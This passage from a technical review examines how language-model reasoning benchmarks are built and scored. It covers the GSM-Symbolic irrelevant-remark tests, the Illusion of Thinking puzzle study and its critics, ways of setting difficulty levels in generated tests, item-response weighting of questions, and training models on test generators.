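The team also took the wider spread of scores on longer questions as a sign of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues reply that scores always vary more as accuracy approaches 50%. This explains only part of the increase, because the standard deviation of scores on 100 independent answers cannot exceed 5 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's was 6.3 on questions with two added conditions. Perhaps those question sets contained fewer than 100 questions.

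Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions produced the strongest result. All 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals, even by Ivanova and colleagues' cautious test. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

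A reader might defend that answer by assuming that the question mentions the small kiwis for a reason, but other errors are harder to defend. One question lists the prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what the buyer should pay now. The right answer is the sum of the listed prices, but o1-preview first took 10% off each one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these questions, so a rerun in March 2026 had to use new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a remark meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 variants, and 945 of the resulting questions were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models scored at most two points lower with the remark than without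 it, which is within the range of chance.

Many of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. But the filter could have made the test too easy, because a model that tends to use a remark will also tend to label it relevant, leaving the remarks least likely to mislead. A second check, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were again too small to distinguish from chance.

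## The Illusion of Thinking puzzles: when one size setting means several things

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, moved from school maths to puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave language models four puzzles and set the size of each with a single number, *N*. Accuracy fell to almost zero once *N* passed a certain value, and the team concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. Critics replied that some of the puzzles were too long to write out and that others had no solution. The team later revised the paper.

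In Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers swap sides by sliding forward into an empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges *N* blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

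The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator accepted only answers that followed every rule and reached the goal. The team collected 25 answers per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

These puzzles have only one instance per size, whereas a random 3-SAT generator can produce many. Every eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the study starts and ends the same way, and the Blocks World layouts follow a fixed pattern. A model's 25 answers at each size are therefore attempts at the same problem. They show how consistently the model solves that problem, but not how it would do on others of the same size.

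On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds failed at large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning got longer as *N* grew, then shorter as they approached the point of collapse, although most were still well below the token limit.

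### What *N* changes in each puzzle

| Puzzle | *N* counts | Fewest moves | *N* = 3 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 | 31 | 1,023 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 15 | 35 | 120 |
| River Crossing | pairs | depends on the boat | 11 | 11 | no solution |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to *N* | – | – | – |

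(The River Crossing row uses the study's boats, which hold two people for up to three pairs and three people for more.)

Tower of Hanoi needs by far the most moves, but adding disks lengthens the solution without making the next move much harder to find. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further in the same direction, and the move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. In Checker Jumping, the solution grows more slowly, but a wrong move can lead to a dead end because checkers can't move backward.

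Even small Blocks World puzzles take some planning. The study's four-block puzzle starts with B on A in the first stack, D on C in the second, and the third stack empty. The goal is a single stack in the first position with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. The obvious start is to move B and then A to the empty stack, which frees the first position for D. But this leaves A on top of B, which has to be placed before A, and the whole solution takes eight moves. A seven-move solution starts by moving B onto D, which seems counterproductive because D has to be placed first, and then moves A to the empty stack and B on top of A.

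*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critical comment on *The Illusion of Thinking*, argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. In Blocks World, a specialised program can easily find a nearly shortest solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. The comment quotes the study's prompt as asking for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. With that wording, a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder problem than the one the simulator graded. The study's revised version prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

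In River Crossing, *N* doesn't measure size consistently. The boat gets bigger between three and four pairs, and four pairs can cross in nine trips, while three pairs need eleven. Shojaee and colleagues say they use *N* mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles, but the change of boat makes even comparisons within River Crossing hard.

### How a steady error rate produces a collapse

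Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing a solution is then

accuracy = *p*^(number of moves).

The table shows the result for Tower of Hanoi if the model gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
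| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model makes each move equally reliably at every size, but its accuracy on the whole puzzle drops from 77% to 2% because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the accuracy. This drop looks like a threshold when plotted against the number of disks, but it is not a phase transition like the one in random 3-SAT, where the instances themselves change from solvable to unsolvable. The same model would still solve Checker Jumping with ten checkers of each colour 89% of the time.

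This calculation shows that a collapse can happen without a change in ability, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the study's results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was almost perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. Suppose its true accuracy with five disks was only 89%, about the lowest value that would give 25 correct answers out of 25 one time in 20. A constant error rate would predict 37% accuracy with eight disks.

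The position of the first mistake is also hard to explain with a constant error rate. Claude often got through about 100 moves of the 10-disk puzzle, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. At a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead always used ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi and asked only for the first *c* moves, so the length of the answer changed but the puzzle did not. They also labelled the disks in random order, to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution, and told the models how to choose each disk. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the rightmost 1. Its position, counted from the right, shows which disk to move, counted from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100,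 so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 as *c* increased.

Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, build up together until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which errors can plausibly go. If *q* is 2, it simplifies to

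accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The next table compares this with a constant error rate. Here *r* is 0.0001, an illustrative value, and the constant rate is the one that gives the same accuracy at 127 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 83% | 100% |
| 63 | 68% | 92% |
| 127 | 46% | 46% |
| 255 | 21% | 14% |
| 511 | 4% | 4% |

Accumulating errors produce a long stretch of near-perfect answers followed by a steeper fall, which is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues saw. Raju and Netrapalli report that their formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, whereas a model that assumed independent errors did not. This supports their explanation but can't establish it, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

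### Does failing to follow a given method count as failing to reason?

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models a method for solving Tower of Hanoi, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They see this as evidence that the models are limited in carrying out logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli observed the same thing but concluded nearly the opposite, that the model has nothing left to reason about and is only making slips. GSM-Symbolic prompted much the same disagreement over arithmetic. Both teams agree that these models could not reliably carry out hundreds of simple steps in writing.

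The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker. Shojaee and colleagues added this puzzle to answer the objection that models already know the Hanoi method. They write that the model only has to execute the steps, but the pseudocode in their appendix tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so it's unsurprising that providing the pseudocode didn't help much.

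Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice causes the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, DeepSeek R1 failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2% of the time at the normal setting. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong. With only one puzzle per size and almost no randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its accuracy will be close to either 0% or 100%. A model that solves a puzzle 18% of the time at the normal setting will usually fail it at temperature zero.

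(A score of 18.2% cannot come from exactly 25 answers, since each answer would count for 4 points. The team filtered out answers in the wrong format, so the number behind each score may have varied.)

### Did the models run out of space?

Lawsen's comment offers a simpler explanation for the collapse in Tower of Hanoi, that the answers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes up roughly this much space:

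| Disks | Tokens for the moves | Fits within 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 40,950 | yes, with little room for reasoning |
| 13 | 81,910 | no |

A failure with 13 or more disks therefore can't be used to judge reasoning, and the revised study leaves those sizes out. But the limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. An early version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, based on the mistaken assumption that models repeat the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the corrected version acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

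The comment argues instead that models choose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The comment also reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, but it ran too few trials for a firm result. Such a program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing one shows that a model can reproduce the method, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves itself.

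Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight disks. This is a good answer to the claim that models only abbreviate, because a model that wrote correct moves and then stopped would produce an incomplete list with no illegal move. However, if the filter for badly formatted answers removed some incomplete lists, early stopping would look rarer than it was.

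Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the space explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

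Even with short answers, the model had to get every move right, so these failures could still come from accumulated errors. But each request started with a clean text, which should have reduced errors that build up within a long answer. Working out the next moves from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder than continuing a familiar sequence from the start. *LEAD* (2026) uses a prompt that includes an intermediate position and instructions not to solve the whole puzzle. Comparing accuracy from different positions with this prompt could help separate the two explanations.

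Researchers interpret the drop in reasoning length differently. Shojaee and colleagues call it a fundamental limit on how models scale their reasoning. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted by the news site The Decoder, regards it as good judgement, since a model gains little from working through thousands of steps by hand when it could write a program. But in the stepwise experiment, the tokens per request also fell once the puzzle became too hard, even though each request asked for only a few moves, so avoiding a long answer probably doesn't fully explain the drop. *Lost in Context* (2026) treats this kind of behaviour as "context anxiety" and uses Tower of Hanoi prompts to measure it. None of this evidence shows that the drop is a fundamental limit.

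### River crossings with no solution

The original study's most serious mistake was in River Crossing, where it used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size.

Whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold only complete pairs. Otherwise some actor would be with other people's agents while their own agent was across the river. The first trip that takes agents over can carry at most three, so at most three pairs are then on the far side. Unless all the agents return, which undoes the progress, one complete pair has to bring the boat back, because two pairs don't fit. At most two pairs are now on the far side. Sending one pair over again only restores the previous position, so all the remaining agents have to cross together. The boat can carry the three agents who remain when there are five pairs, but not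 the four who remain when there are six.

A boat that holds four removes the problem, because two pairs can cross, one pair can return, and the group can repeat this until everyone is over. A hundred pairs need at most 197 trips, but they repeat the same routine throughout.

No answer to the six-pair puzzle could have passed the simulator, so every model would score zero however well it reasoned. The random constraint problems that became unsolvable as they grew lowered solvers' success rates in the same way. Lawsen's comment adds that models received zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. It gives no evidence that they did recognise this, but any model that did would have scored the same as one that wrote nonsense.

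The comment's footnote credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with enough of the work to deserve first authorship, and Lawsen with the main idea, the experiments and spotting the River Crossing mistake. Lawsen later explained that the comment was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's account of intending "obvious satire" and then learning from a researcher that reviewers regularly see serious submissions of similar quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as error-ridden. Shin (2025) had discussed it as genuine research for a journal club and published a correction after learning it was a joke, but added that it raised concerns many researchers share. The comment's argument about six pairs is still correct, and anyone can check it independently.

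In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues limit River Crossing to fewer than six pairs because larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They argue that their main finding stands because most of the models already failed with three pairs, where 11 trips are enough. This is a fair defence of the results for those models. Neither a long solution nor an impossible puzzle can explain an error in one example with only two pairs. Claude sent both actors across and then concluded that it had broken a rule, although both agents were still on the other bank.

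The defence doesn't extend to reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of a range of solvable crossings. It had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst when the boat held three and there were four or, especially, five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that their models had seen few larger river crossings in training, which may also explain differences between models, but neither study tested this.

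Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the hard five-pair case to a phase transition, with easier puzzles on both sides. But puzzles with more than five pairs can't be solved with a boat for three, so the larger puzzles that the model solved all had a bigger boat. The argument above suggests that the boat's size explains the difficulty more directly. With five pairs and a boat for three, the agents can cross in only one way: three go over, one returns with their actor, and the last three follow. With a boat for four, a simple routine works for any number of pairs.

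Later studies have chosen their puzzles more carefully. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) varies the boat's capacity separately and checks which combinations have a solution before choosing its puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, which avoids both unsolvable puzzles and answers too long to fit.

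### Results from 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine kinds of problem, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and SAT. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and report high accuracy on small problems, then abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, as problems got larger. Newer models still showed the pattern, although the size at which it appears can differ between models.

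Utsho and colleagues predicted that a model's accuracy would fall gradually if it truly reasons and collapse suddenly if it matches patterns. But they also use the formula *p*^(number of moves) to explain that small errors compound into a sharp collapse. A model that applies the right method with a small, steady error rate will therefore also collapse, so an abrupt drop can't distinguish the two kinds of model.

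The Illusion of Thinking places a model's collapse point where accuracy falls most steeply, but every declining curve has a steepest part. For a hypothetical model that gets 99.9% of its Tower of Hanoi moves right, the collapse point lies between nine and ten disks, although nothing about the model changes there.

The checking program for Checker Jumping also seems too lenient. The rules allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the published program checks only that the space in between isn't empty, so a checker could jump over one of its own colour and the move would still pass. This would make scores too high, so it can't explain the drops, but it shows that a grader can be consistent and still accept invalid solutions.

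## How difficulty levels are set and weighted in recent generated tests

The size of the Apple puzzles did not reliably predict how difficult they were for a model. Test designers in 2026 have mainly handled this problem either by calculating a difficulty level from the structure of each instance or by adjusting the generator until a chosen model succeeds at a set rate.

### Levels based on structure

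Each generator in Reasoning Core, the suite by Lacombe and colleagues, has a difficulty level that can be fractional. The program randomly rounds settings that must be whole numbers up or down. If a difficulty level corresponds to 4.3 variables, for example, the program can use four variables in 70% of instances and five in the rest.

The evidence that the difficulty setting controls difficulty is weak. The test with GPT-5 compared only levels 0 and 5, so it can't show whether the levels in between are in the right order. Level 5 in one task may also be much harder than level 5 in another. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed generated problems on a scale from 0 to 1 within each of three domains, and Qwen3-8B solved 88.8% of the symbolic problems but only 20.1% of the algorithmic ones. The paper also notes that harder graph problems come with longer prompts, which makes the effects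 of structure and length hard to separate.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, calculate a score for every instance. Their generator, TRACE, lists facts about events in time, such as "A overlaps B", and asks whether another relation follows. The score is

difficulty = (number of events)^1.75 × average weight of the stated relations.

TRACE gives "equals" a weight of 0.8, "before" and "after" 1.0, and "meets", where one event ends as the other begins, 1.1. The weight is 1.5 if two events share only a start or only an end, and 2.0 if they overlap or one lies inside the other. With 16 events and an average weight of 1.45, the score is 128 × 1.45, or about 185, which is TRACE's hardest level.

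Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by judging how much work each relation requires. They set the exponent so that the simplest possible inference, with three events and two facts, would score 10. The average weight of all 13 relations is 1.46, so the exponent is 1.75 (3^1.75 × 1.46 is about 10). If they had scored the same problem 20, the exponent would have been 2.38, and doubling the number of events would multiply the score by 5.2 instead of 3.4. The exponent therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of unit, not from any measurement of models.

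They then tested eight models on 200 questions at each of six difficulty levels and report a correlation of −0.96 between difficulty and accuracy. This figure averages eight correlations, one per model, which range from −0.85 to −0.99. Each uses only six data points, the model's average accuracy at each level. Such a correlation shows that accuracy falls fairly steadily from level to level, but not how well the difficulty score predicts success on a single question. If a model's accuracy fell in a straight line from 93.5% to 72.5%, GPT-5-mini's values at the easiest and hardest levels, the correlation would be −1 over the six averages but only about −0.19 over the individual questions.

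The result also provides little evidence about the formula, because nearly all the variation in scores came from the number of events, which rose from 3 to 16. Dividing the published scores by the number of events to the power 1.75 gives an average weight between 1.37 and 1.49 at every level. The experiment therefore didn't test whether "overlaps" is twice as hard as "before".

"Accuracy" here means that the final answer and every written step were correct. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell 21 points between the easiest and hardest levels, but its score on final answers alone fell 10.5 points, from 98.0% to 87.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97.5% of the hardest questions correctly, but its steps were all correct on only 75.5%. Scoring only final answers may be too generous, because TRACE builds 13 yes-or-no questions for each pair of events and the answer to only one is "yes". If the sample reflected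 this, always answering "no" would score 92%. DeepSeek R1's result also depended on the 8,192-token limit, which its reasoning exceeded on 74 of the 200 hardest questions.

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) describe the levels in *ArgGYM* as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". The problems consist of arguments that attack or support one another, and a model may have to work out which claims survive or add an argument that defeats a claim. Each of the 12 tasks has 15 levels, which vary features such as the length of derivations and the number of attackers.

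Models tended to do worse at higher levels. GPT-OSS-120B completed 45.2% of the problems at levels 1 to 5 and 16.0% at levels 11 to 15, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.1% to 76.5%. But once Deveci and colleagues accounted for the structural features, the level number had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks, as would be expected if the number only labels a bundle of features. In the task of judging whether claims are accepted, errors were associated with longer derivations and undecided claims, not with the number of claims in the question.

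How steep the decline looks again depends on the scoring. On that task, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of fully correct answers fell from 72.5% on the lowest five levels to 10.0% on the highest five, while its partial-credit score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5 out of 100.

### Levels tuned to one model's accuracy

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, define difficulty by how often a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeds. Their test has 15 types of puzzle in English, Korean or both, each with an Easy, a Medium and a Hard level. For each type, the tuning works as follows:

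1. The team picks generator settings that are likely to affect difficulty, such as the number of clues.
2. The generator produces 100 puzzles for each level with trial settings.
3. Gemini 3 Flash attempts them at medium reasoning effort.
4. The team compares its accuracy with the target range, which is 65–85% for Easy, 40–60% for Medium and 15–35% for Hard. If a level falls outside its range, they change the settings and return to step 2.
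5. They accept the settings once all three levels are in range and neighbouring levels differ by at least 10 percentage points.

All 51 levels tuned this way ended up within their ranges. For eight puzzle types, the team reused the English settings in Korean without retuning them, to compare the two languages fairly. Three of these 24 Korean levels were too easy, by 2 to 7 points.

Repeating the loop until a level passes can let some unsuitable settings through. With 100 puzzles, a setting on which the model's true accuracy is 62% has more than a one-in-three chance of landing in the Medium range. Choi and colleagues checked for this by generating 50 new puzzles for each of 24 levels. Accuracy stayed within the intended range on 20 levels and missed it by at most 7 points on the other four, a gap consistent with chance. Easy, Medium and Hard kept their order in every task.

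In the tuned settings, harder puzzles are not always larger. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the most obvious measure of size did not grow steadily from Easy to Hard, and in 2 of those 7 it shrank.

| Puzzle | Easy | Hard | Gemini 3 Flash, Easy to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English cipher | 20–24 letters, one layer of encryption | 6–10 letters, two layers | 75% to 23% |
| Korean kinship terms | 4–5 family links, 15 irrelevant remarks | 2–3 links, 112 irrelevant remarks | 77% to 31% |
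| Sudoku in English | 41 given digits | 33 given digits | 81% to 23% |

These comparisons show that an evaluator who ranked the cipher puzzles by length would get their order of difficulty backwards. They don't rule out that size adds difficulty, because the team changed other settings at the same time. A longer text with the same two layers of encryption might well be harder still.

### How well tuned levels carry over to other models

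Choi and colleagues retuned four tasks using two other reference models. The table shows accuracy on the English cipher at Easy, Medium and Hard, in that order.

| Settings tuned to | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82 / 80 / 36% | 73 / 55 / 22% | 93 / 91 / 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73 / 11 / 6% | 47 / 15 / 14% | 82 / 55 / 21% |

The order of the levels holds throughout this table, but the accuracies differ greatly. The Medium puzzles tuned to DeepSeek are nearly as hard for Gemini as the Hard ones, while those tuned to Qwen are nearly as easy as the Easy ones. Choi and colleagues therefore claim only that the order tends to carry over to other models. Across 12 models and 25 tasks, accuracy fell with each harder level in 255 of 300 model-task pairs. One exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on the kinship puzzles, where it solved 59% of the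 Easy, 54% of the Medium and 77% of the Hard ones.

Tuned levels also go out of date. Gemini 3 Flash, the reference model, scored between 17% and 38% on the Hard Sudoku and dice-scoring puzzles in English and Korean. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, solved at least 92% of the Hard Sudoku puzzles in both languages, but only 36% of the Hard dice-scoring puzzles in English and 45% in Korean. The two kinds of Hard puzzle were therefore similarly difficult for the reference model but very different in difficulty for the stronger one. The reference model's overall score of 52.3% also doesn't measure its ability, because the team chose the settings to produce roughly that score.

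Structural levels avoid this problem because a count such as 16 events doesn't change over time, and anyone can calculate the level without running a model. They suit comparisons between models released years apart. Tuned levels are better for putting different kinds of puzzles on a common scale, but only for models similar to the reference model. A test could use both by fixing its levels structurally and publishing several models' accuracy at each one. Difficulty can also be measured by counting a solver's dead ends, as Richardson and Sabharwal did for rule reasoning, but this count also may not match what language models find hard.

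### Estimating difficulty from many models

Using many models makes the scale less dependent on any one of them. The *one-parameter item response model*, which comes from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty *b*. Then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*))).

A language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed answers. For multiple-choice questions, an extra term accounts for lucky guesses.

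Sun and colleagues used this method on 25 well-known tests. They ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters on 21 of the tests and used published results for the other four, which test AI agents. They prefer the method to a simple failure rate because difficulty should depend on which models fail as well as how many.

The one-parameter version doesn't use that information when every model answers every question equally often. Apart from the guessing term, its estimate of a question's difficulty then depends only on the total number of correct answers, not on which models gave them. It ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates but spaces them differently. A two-parameter version would account for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Sun and colleagues compared the two versions using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.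 The criterion favoured the one-parameter version for 21 tests, and the two-parameter fits for the other four were unreliable.

The estimates still depend on the 12 reference models. If none of them can solve either of two questions, both questions get the same difficulty, even if one is far harder. Leaving out any one model barely changed the estimates, with average correlations of at least 0.97 on every test. This suggests the existing scale is stable, but it doesn't show what adding a much stronger model would do.

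### How weights can reverse a ranking

Once each question has a difficulty, we can describe a test by the weight it gives each difficulty level. Suppose two models have the following accuracies, and two tests contain the same kinds of questions in different proportions.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score with shares of 80/10/10 | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.830** | 0.550 |
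| Model B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.775 | **0.600** |

Model A scores 5.5 points higher than Model B on the first test and 5 points lower on the second, although neither model has changed. If medium and hard questions have equal shares, A leads whenever more than five-ninths of the questions are easy.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far the weights can distort such a comparison:

change in the gap between two models ≤ *L* × *W*.

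*W* is the average distance that weight must move along the scale to turn one set of weights into the other. *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty.

Suppose easy, medium and hard in the example lie at 0, 0.5 and 1. Model B's lead over A is −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 at these levels, so it grows by 0.15 per half unit and *L* is 0.3. Changing the weights from 80/10/10 to equal shares moves 46.7% of the weight from easy to medium and then 23.3% from medium to hard, each over a distance of 0.5, so *W* is 0.35. The limit is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. B's overall lead changes by exactly this amount, from −0.055 to 0.050. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the gap under the intended weights is larger than the limit, and here the gap is less than half the limit.

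The result is more useful as a warning than as a way to correct scores, because *L* is usually unknown. An evaluator who knows both models' accuracy across the scale can calculate the score for any weights directly.

### Mismatches and gaps in 25 tests

Sun and colleagues compared each test's weights with equal weights across its difficulty scale, which runs from 0 for the test's easiest question to 1 for its hardest. The mismatch, *W*, was at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 tests and 0.164 in the maths test MATH-500. MATH-500's mismatch could shift the overall gap between two models by up to 4.9 points if the gap changed at a steady rate across the scale, by at most 30 points in total.

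They also looked for gaps, ranges of difficulty with no questions, where a test can miss an improvement. They proved that if an improvement covers a range no wider than the test's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect it more often than it raises a false alarm. If the range is wider, enough repeated runs will reveal it. Eight of the 25 tests had a gap of at least 0.10, and six of those have 50 questions or fewer.

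Small tests would have large gaps even if their questions were scattered evenly. The last column of the table gives the expected largest gap if one question lay at each end and the others fell at random in between.

| Test | Questions | Distance from equal weights | Largest gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME26 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
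| AMC23 (competition maths) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| ZebraLogic (generated logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.007 |

The gaps in the two AIME tests are close to what 30 questions would produce by chance, while HumanEval's is nearly five times as large as expected by chance. Sun and colleagues correctly argue that a gap limits a small test whatever caused it. But the size of a gap also depends on the scaling, since a single unusually hard question can stretch the scale and leave an empty range below it.

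The theorem's worst case, an improvement that stays entirely inside a gap, would also contradict the one-parameter model behind the difficulty estimates. In that model, a rise in ability improves the chance of success on every question. If ability rises from 0 to 1, the chance rises from 50% to 73% on a question with difficulty 0 and from 12% to 27% on one with difficulty 2. Real training may produce uneven gains, but they are probably concentrated in particular skills more than in narrow bands of difficulty.

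Sun and colleagues fill gaps in difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing questions. Their program, BenchFill, targets the middle of a gap, estimates each new version's difficulty from the reference models' answers, and starts the next round from the versions closest to the target. Adding three questions reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Designers of a generated test can instead look for settings that produce questions of the missing difficulty, much as Choi and colleagues did.

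### The case for equal weights

Sun and colleagues recommend equal weights across the difficulty scale when evaluators have no particular use in mind. They consider two models whose average difference in accuracy is known, and suppose that an opponent can choose where on the scale the difference lies. Only equal weights prevent the opponent from making the measured difference smaller than the true average, because under any other weights the opponent can put the better model's advantage in regions that count for less.

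But the "true average" in this argument already weights every part of the scale equally. If one fixed the average difference under different weights, the same reasoning would favour those weights. The proof therefore shows that equal weights best preserve an equally weighted average, but it doesn't explain why that average should matter.

Whether weights are equal also depends on how one measures difficulty. Suppose five questions have difficulties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the item response model. They are evenly spaced on that scale, but a model with an ability of 0 fails them 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% of the time, so most of them are close together near the top of a failure-rate scale. Weights that are equal across one scale are therefore unequal across the other. Sun and colleagues say that equal weights are a default and not the best choice for every purpose. They are a reasonable convention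 if the evaluator states them, but they are no more neutral than the scale they are based on, and language tasks have no natural difficulty scale.

Lacombe and colleagues also chose different weights for different purposes. Their data for early training has 80% of its examples at level 0 and the rest at levels 1 and 2, while their data for later training is split equally among levels 0, 3 and 5. An average score on one mixture would be a poor guide to performance on the other.

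### Training on the generator that supplies the test

Several of these suites provide both training data and tests. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on problems from ArgGYM to measure the effect of such training. The program that checks answers supplied the reward, and the generator produced new problems that did not overlap with the test. The training favoured combinations of task and level that the model currently solved about half the time, so the mix of problems changed as the model improved.

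| Test problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six tasks that require changing an argument | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six tasks that require analysing or formalising one | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Combinations of task and level not used in training, levels 1–12 | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels 13–15, above all training levels | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The model could not have memorised these answers, and it improved even at levels it had never practised, so it had evidently learned something that applies across the generator's problems. On 13 tests from other sources, however, its scores changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 points. The largest gain, on the science test GPQA Diamond, came partly from the model finishing more answers within the token limit. Among questions where neither version ran out of tokens, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

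The model had little room to improve on two outside tests of reasoning with exceptions. It already scored 92.8% on BoardgameQA and 94.1% on LogicNMR, and gained just over one point on each. But it also stayed at about 70% on DEFREASING and 50% on Belief-R, which test related skills, even though it had plenty of room to improve on them. The experiment covers a single model and training run, so the amount of transfer could differ with other models or runs.

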